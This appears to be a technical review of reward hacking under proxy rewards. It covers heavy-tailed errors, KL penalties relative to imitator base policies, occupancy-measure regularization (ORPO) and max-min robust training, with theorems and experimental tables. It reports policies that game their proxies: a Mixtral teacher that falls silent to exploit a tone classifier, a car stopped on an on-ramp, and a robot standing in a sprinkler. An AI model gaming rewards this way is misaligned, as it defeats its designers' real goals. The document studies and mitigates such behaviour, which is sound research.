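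El-Mhamdi and Hoang used the same threshold model to study how well U and V correlate among the top-scoring responses. When V is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the correlation drops to zero and V levels off. When the error follows a power law, the correlation becomes negative. A response with low V needs a larger error to pass the threshold, and power-law errors exceed a higher cutoff by more on average, so the highest scores tend to go to worse responses. From this case, they roughly estimate that with a correlation of 0.99 between proxy and goal, developers should keep at least the top 14% of candidates, and that keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

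Selection can lower average utility below the base policy's level only if errors depend on utility V, because when they are independent, a higher V never makes a response less likely to be selected.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true utility V is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of V, but V no longer goes to infinity as the threshold for selecting responses rises. Almost every response that passes a high threshold comes from the middle band, where large errors are possible. The paper gives the limit of V as 0, but it should be 1, since responses at the top of the band pass most easily. If errors occur only where V is between −3 and −2, the limit falls to −2 and selection becomes harmful.

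El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a worse case with heavy tails. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of utility V, but its tail is slightly thicker where V is lower. As the selection threshold rises, selection increasingly favors low V, and average utility goes to minus infinity.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that error is independent of utility, V, and worked out two cases. In one, V is exponential and the error follows a power law, with larger errors more likely when V is low. Utility then falls to zero, its lowest possible value, and falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so a lighter tail isn't always safer in the dependent case.

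In their other case, V and X are jointly normal with mean zero. If V has variance a, X has variance b, and their covariance is c, then for large t

E[V | U > t] ≈ t·(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that V has a larger variance than X (a > b). The covariance c can't exceed √(ab) in size, so a + c is positive and utility rises. Without that assumption, c can be less than −a. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, utility falls by a quarter of a point for every point that proxy reward rises, even though both variables are light-tailed.

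The quantity a + c is the covariance between V and U. Under joint normality, optimization therefore does harm only when the proxy is already negatively correlated with utility on ordinary responses, which developers could discover by comparing its scores with human judgments. The average of V given U is also linear in U, so utility either consistently rises or consistently falls as U increases.

In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, by contrast, gold reward rose and then fell with more optimization. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes the curve as roughly quadratic. Neither joint normality nor the light-tailed, independent errors of Theorem 6 can produce that curve. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and utility are dependent, so policies that seek high errors also pick up features that people dislike.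 They also allow that the reward models in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's study may have had heavy-tailed errors. Measuring how far utility falls could help distinguish the two explanations, because independent heavy-tailed errors could bring it back to the base policy's level but no lower.

### A base policy that only imitates people

A KL penalty also relies on the assumption that staying close to the base policy is safe. A language model's base policy is trained to imitate human text, and Cohen and colleagues argue that a policy can stay close to this imitator while behaving in ways the people who wrote that text never would.

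Part of the problem is the direction of the divergence. Training an imitator reduces KL(people‖imitator), which is large if the imitator rules out things people do but barely increases if it allows things they never do. Suppose people never take a certain action and the imitator takes it 0.1% of the time. This adds only 0.001 nats to KL(people‖imitator). A new policy identical to the imitator would incur no KL penalty, yet KL(policy‖people) would be infinite.

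Their main theorem applies to an idealized Bayesian imitator, which averages over all computable models of the people's behavior and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For any such model and any kind of event that has never happened, a second model could make the same predictions until the event occurs and then switch to a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. If the switch adds Δ bits to the program, the second model starts with about 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first, and no data from before the event can distinguish them.

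When the event occurs, the imitator therefore still assigns a probability of roughly 2^(−Δ) to the reward-seeking behavior. A trained policy can adopt that behavior with a total KL divergence of about Δ bits (13.9 nats if Δ is 20), however long the behavior continues. More human data barely helps, because the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows extremely slowly. The argument does not depend on heavy tails, since the reward lies between 0 and 1. The choice of divergence still matters, because the chi-squared divergence of the same switch would be about a million with Δ = 20.

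Cohen and colleagues tested part of this idea with the language model Mixtral. They trained a policy to play a teacher talking to a student, played by the original Mixtral, and gave it more reward when the student's replies had a more positive tone. They capped the KL divergence over each whole conversation at 10 or 20 nats. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the tone classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5. Starting this pattern used much of the 20 nats, and continuing it used very little. With 10 nats, the teacher did this less reliably. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat policy's in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat policy's in 85%.

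With a KL budget of 10 nats, a policy can always do what the base policy does in about one in 22,000 conversations. "RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do" questions whether even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student. When the conversations were longer but the budget was the same, the trained policy, playing the teacher, stayed silent at least as often, so a low KL divergence per token can be misleading.

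The experiment supports the claim that a policy can steer an imitator into a simple pattern with only a small KL penalty. It doesn't test the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple, and no real language model is an ideal Bayesian imitator. Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base policy with a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any sufficiently plausible model of the people it imitates, and asks for help with the remaining probability. If the true model is among the plausible ones, a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the people it imitates. But they had no practical way to build such an imitator, so they could not test the proposal.

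## Penalizing the states a policy visits instead of the actions it chooses

*Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the example of a self-driving car on a road beside a cliff to show why penalizing action choices may not be enough. The base policy drives slowly and safely, while the proxy reward favors arriving quickly. A slightly higher chance of a sharp turn toward the edge barely changes the car's action probabilities, but it makes a crash far more likely. A KL penalty strong enough to prevent this would also prevent most useful changes. The paper instead proposes comparing the occupancy measures of the learned and base policies.

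### Occupancy measures and correlated proxies

A policy's occupancy measure is the share of its time that it spends in each state-action pair, with later steps counting for less:

μπ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The sum runs over time steps t = 0, 1, 2, …. The discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) sets how slowly later steps lose weight, and multiplying by 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. A state-only version sums the shares of all actions in each state.

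A policy's average utility per step is the average of V(s, a), weighted by these shares. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same average utility, whatever V is. The 2024 version of the paper relied on this fact. If utility lies between 0 and 1, the average utilities of two policies differ by at most the total absolute difference between their occupancy measures.

A 2025 revision adds the assumption that U is an r-correlated proxy, meaning that its correlation with V is r > 0 over the state-action pairs that the base policy visits. Laidlaw explains in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* that the base policy represents the behavior designers had in mind when they wrote the reward, or the behavior that supplied the data for learning it. A learned reward meets this assumption if it is accurate enough on that behavior. For example, if its mean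 squared error is at most 10% of the variance of V, then r is at least 0.9.

The assumption does not cover behavior outside the base policy's range. In one traffic simulation, the proxy is the average speed of all cars and the true utility depends on commute times. The two are correlated when people drive normally, but a policy trained on the proxy permanently stops a car on the on-ramp. Highway traffic then never slows for merging cars, while everyone behind the stopped car waits forever.

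### Theorem 5.1: a lower bound on true utility

Let ΔU and ΔV be the changes in average proxy reward and average true utility when the new policy replaces the base policy, in units of each quantity's standard deviation under the base policy. Theorem 5.1 says that

ΔV ≥ (ΔU − √((1 − r²)·χ²)) / r

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. The new policy must visit only state-action pairs that the base policy also visits.

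To prove this, rescale U and V to u and v, which have mean zero and variance one under the base policy. Now take u − r·v, the part of the proxy left over after subtracting what true utility predicts. Under the base policy its mean is zero and its variance is 1 + r² − 2r², or 1 − r². Its average under the new policy is ΔU − r·ΔV. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which earlier gave a ceiling on the mean error when its variance is finite, gives

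ΔU − r·ΔV ≤ √(1 − r²)·√χ²

and rearranging this gives the theorem.

The theorem suggests maximizing the average of U minus λ·√χ², with λ equal to √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation. Any policy that beats the base policy on this objective also has higher true utility. The square root is important because, for a small change in the policy, the gain in reward is proportional to the change, while KL and chi-squared are proportional to its square. A penalty proportional to either divergence would therefore always allow some small harmful change, whereas √χ² shrinks at the same rate as the gain.

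This objective can certify an improvement, but it doesn't guarantee that one is available. ΔU cannot exceed √χ², and the bound is positive only if ΔU exceeds √(1 − r²) times that maximum, which is about 44% of it when r = 0.9 and 87% when r = 0.5.

Lemma A.3 shows that for every r between 0 and 1 there is an environment in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound is never positive. For r = 0.5, its construction amounts to a chatbot with two kinds of prompt. On two-thirds of prompts, the chatbot chooses between a good answer (V = 1, U = 1) and a bad one (V = −1, U = 0), and the base policy gives each half the time. On the other third, V = 0 and U = −1 whatever the chatbot does. Always giving the good answer raises true utility by 0.82 standard deviations, but the theorem guarantees only that it won't fall by more than 0.60. The best policy under the penalized objective is the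 base policy, so training would not find the improvement. Lemma A.4 shows that for every r there is also an environment in which maximizing the bound maximizes true utility.

### Theorem A.5: a small change in actions

An action-distribution penalty cannot offer the same guarantee (Theorem A.5). For every f-divergence, a family that includes KL and chi-squared, and every way of scaling the penalty, there is an environment with an r-correlated proxy in which some policy beats the base policy on the penalized objective but has lower true utility.

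The table shows the construction with r = 0.5 and γ = 0.99. The only choice that matters is whether to stay in state 3 or move permanently to state 4. At each step in state 3, the base policy moves with probability 1% and the new policy with probability 2%.

| State | True utility | Proxy reward | Time under base policy | Time under new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
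| 2 | −1 | −1 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | 12.5% | 16.7% |

Both rewards average zero under the base policy. Under the new policy, the proxy reward rises by 0.083 and true utility falls by the same amount. The two policies' action probabilities differ only in state 3, where the KL divergence is 0.0039 nats. The new policy spends 8.3% of its time there, so the average KL divergence is about 0.0003 nats. The coefficient β would have to be above 250 for the KL penalty to outweigh the gain in proxy reward. With γ = 0.999 and exit probabilities of 0.1% and 0.2%, β would have to be about 2,600.

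The average penalty is so small because the policy incurs it only in state 3, but receives the extra proxy reward at every step in state 4.

The chi-squared divergence between the state occupancies is 0.028, so by Theorem 5.1 true utility can fall by at most 0.122, or 0.125 if the divergence counts actions as well as states. The theorem's penalty of 0.144 exceeds the gain of 0.083, so the new policy scores below the base policy once the penalty is subtracted.

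This example and the chatbot example have the same correlation, and in both the proxy reward gain is half of √χ², but true utility falls in one and rises in the other. An objective that depends only on the correlation, the proxy reward gain and χ² cannot accept the good change without also accepting the bad one.

### Averages, sums and language models

Theorem A.5 is about the average action penalty per step. The discounted sum of the penalties, which is 1/(1 − γ) times larger, does limit how far the occupancy measure can move. This second claim rests on this report's own argument.

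Suppose a run stops after each step with probability 1 − γ. Its last state-action pair then follows the occupancy measure exactly. The KL divergence between two policies' last pairs cannot exceed the divergence between their whole runs, because the last pair is only part of a run. The divergence between whole runs is the expected total of the action divergences over the steps of a run. Since a run reaches step t with probability γᵗ, this total is the discounted sum.

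In the example, the sum is 0.033 nats and the KL divergence between the occupancy measures is 0.014. Because utility lies between −1 and 1, a sum of 0.033 nats alone implies that true utility falls by at most 0.26. This bound is looser than the one in Theorem 5.1, but it hardly changes when γ rises to 0.999. The counterexample therefore shows the danger of a penalty that ignores how long an action's consequences last. A penalty on actions can account for how long they last, but it will also penalize different actions that lead to the same states.

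For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the two kinds of penalty coincide. If the prompt is the state and the whole response is one action, the policy does not affect which states occur. The ratio of the occupancies therefore equals the ratio of the response probabilities, and every f-divergence has the same value whether it compares action distributions or occupancy measures (Lemma A.6). If each token is instead an action and the state is the text so far, only one sequence of tokens leads to each state, so the KL divergence between occupancy measures equals the discounted sum of the per-token KL divergences (Lemma A.7). The usual KL penalty in RLHF is already a sum over tokens, so the counterexample does not apply to it.

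Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to diverge for language models that hold long conversations or use tools. Whether they do depends on what counts as a state. If the state is the full transcript, including users' replies and tool outputs, each state has only one possible history. The probabilities of the replies and outputs are the same under both policies and cancel from the density ratio, so the KL equality still holds even though the environment is random. (Lemma A.7 assumes a deterministic environment, but this part of its proof doesn't need one.) If the state is something like the contents of a file system, many transcripts lead to the same state and the penalties differ. An occupancy penalty could then discourage the agent from deleting files without penalizing harmless changes in wording.

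### The ORPO algorithm

In a large environment, nobody can calculate occupancy measures exactly. Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), estimates their ratio with a second neural network, called a discriminator. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Run both policies and record the state-action pairs they visit.
2. Train the discriminator to tell which policy each pair came from. A perfectly trained discriminator's output d(s, a) is the logarithm of the density ratio.
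3. Estimate χ² as the new policy's average of eᵈ − 1, and subtract λ·eᵈ/√χ² from the reward for each pair.
4. Update the policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

If the new policy visits a pair 100 times as often as the base policy does, that pair therefore incurs 100 times the penalty of one that both visit equally often. Because eᵈ can become very large, the researchers clipped the penalty and dropped the most extreme 1% of values at each end when estimating χ². Training crashed without clipping, but making the clipping limit ten times larger or smaller had little effect. These fixes weaken the link to the theorem, because a clipped penalty stops growing for the rarest states and the trimmed estimate leaves out the largest ratios.

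They tested the method in the traffic simulation and three other multi-step environments. In a pandemic simulator, the policy sets lockdown levels and the proxy leaves out political costs. In a diabetes simulator, the policy gives insulin and the proxy rewards spending less on it. In a small gridworld, a robot that waters tomatoes also gets proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. They also ran RLHF on a 1.4-billion-parameter model, with a 70-million-parameter reward model as the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter one as the true utility.

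The table gives median true utility over five runs, in thousands for traffic and glucose. Higher is better.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, action chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
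| Proxy, state-action KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Proxy, state-action chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True utility | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

The glucose results give the clearest support for comparing occupancies. An action penalty left patients slightly worse off than the base policy did, while an occupancy penalty did nearly as well as training on true utility. Nearly all of this improvement came from comparing occupancies, since switching from KL to chi-squared added only 1.3. Slightly smaller insulin doses are a minor change in actions, but over time they take a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. In the pandemic simulator, every penalty missed most of the available improvement.

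In RLHF, where only the choice of divergence matters, the medians were close, at 16.94 ± 0.07 for chi-squared and 16.81 ± 0.27 for KL. Chi-squared was more consistent. When GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' answers with the base policy's, the chi-squared models won between 52% and 54% of the time. The KL models' win rates ranged from 12% to 54%, because one of the five runs ended in reward hacking.

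All these results use the coefficient that gave the highest true utility, which developers could not measure in practice, so it matters that a penalty works over a wide range of coefficients. In RLHF, policies trained with the chi-squared penalty beat the base policy over a hundredfold range, while those trained with KL did so over only about a threefold range.

The experiments don't closely follow the coefficient that Theorem 5.1 suggests. In traffic, glucose and the gridworld, the best state-action chi-squared coefficient was a fifth of the proxy's standard deviation, which the formula gives only if the correlation r is about 0.98. If the correlation was lower, the penalty in the best runs was too weak for the guarantee to apply. In glucose, a coefficient equal to the full standard deviation should be safe for any positive correlation, yet median true utility fell to −113.3, well below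 the base policy's. The most likely explanation is that training failed to maximize the penalized objective, perhaps because the estimated ratios were poor.

### Heavy tails and the worst correlated reward

Kwa and colleagues see the occupancy proposal as complementary to their own work. Comparing occupancies deals with small changes in action that have large consequences, but it doesn't fix KL regularization's weakness to heavy-tailed reward errors.

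Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, kept the chi-squared divergence but changed the objective. They look for the policy that does best under the worst reward function whose correlation with the proxy is r:

maximize over π the minimum over R of E[R]

where R ranges over all rewards with that correlation and a fixed mean and variance under the base policy. The inner minimum has an exact solution. Any such reward, once standardized, is r·u + √(1 − r²)·w, where w has mean zero and variance one and is uncorrelated with u. The first part changes by r·ΔU. For the second, the worst w is lowest where the new policy has most increased its visits, after allowing for the part of the increase that u accounts for. This gives

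ΔV ≥ r·ΔU − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − ΔU²)

In the four-state example, the new bound is −0.083, compared with −0.122 from Theorem 5.1. It equals the actual change in true utility because the true utility there happens to be the worst reward consistent with the proxy. But squaring both sides of the condition shows that the new bound is positive for exactly the same policies as the old one, so it measures the possible loss more accurately without certifying any more improvements. It also fails in the chatbot example.

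Liu and colleagues also found that the discriminator in the original ORPO code was undertrained. In the traffic environment, its loss stayed at about 1.4, close to the 1.39 (2·log 2) expected of a discriminator that cannot tell the policies apart. With many more updates per round, the loss fell below 0.2. Laidlaw and colleagues had found that their discriminator matched the exact ratios well in the glucose environment.

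The next table compares the original ORPO, ORPO with the longer discriminator training, and the new max-min method. True utility is in each environment's own units, with glucose in thousands. Worst-case utility is in units of the standard deviation under the base policy and excludes state-action pairs that the base policy never visited.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
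| True utility, ORPO | −666 | −12.84 | −49.7 | 16.51 | 9.10 |
| True utility, ORPO with longer training | −799 | −11.06 | −48.3 | – | 7.96 |
| True utility, max-min | −750 | −11.01 | −48.2 | 16.32 | 8.24 |
| Worst case, ORPO | −19,600 | −5.3 million | −27.5 | −1.84 | −1.51 |
| Worst case, max-min | −268 | −63 | −1.7 | −0.10 | −1.37 |

Max-min beats the original ORPO in every worst-case comparison, as expected, since it was trained on that measure. On true utility, the original ORPO wins in three of the five environments. The fall of 5.3 million standard deviations shows that ORPO's policy often visited states that were extremely rare under the base policy, but it is not a plausible forecast for any real utility function. Better density ratios didn't reliably help either, since the longer training improved true utility in two environments and reduced it in two.

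Liu and colleagues chose r by worst-case performance, which doesn't require knowing the true utility. In the gridworld, the choice of r had a large effect: max-min training scored 8.24 with r = 0.4, but only 0.13 with r = 0.1 and 0.16 with r = 0.7, both far below the base policy's 5.96. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers could instead estimate r by measuring the true utility of a sample of the base policy's behavior, then train with the lower end of the confidence interval.
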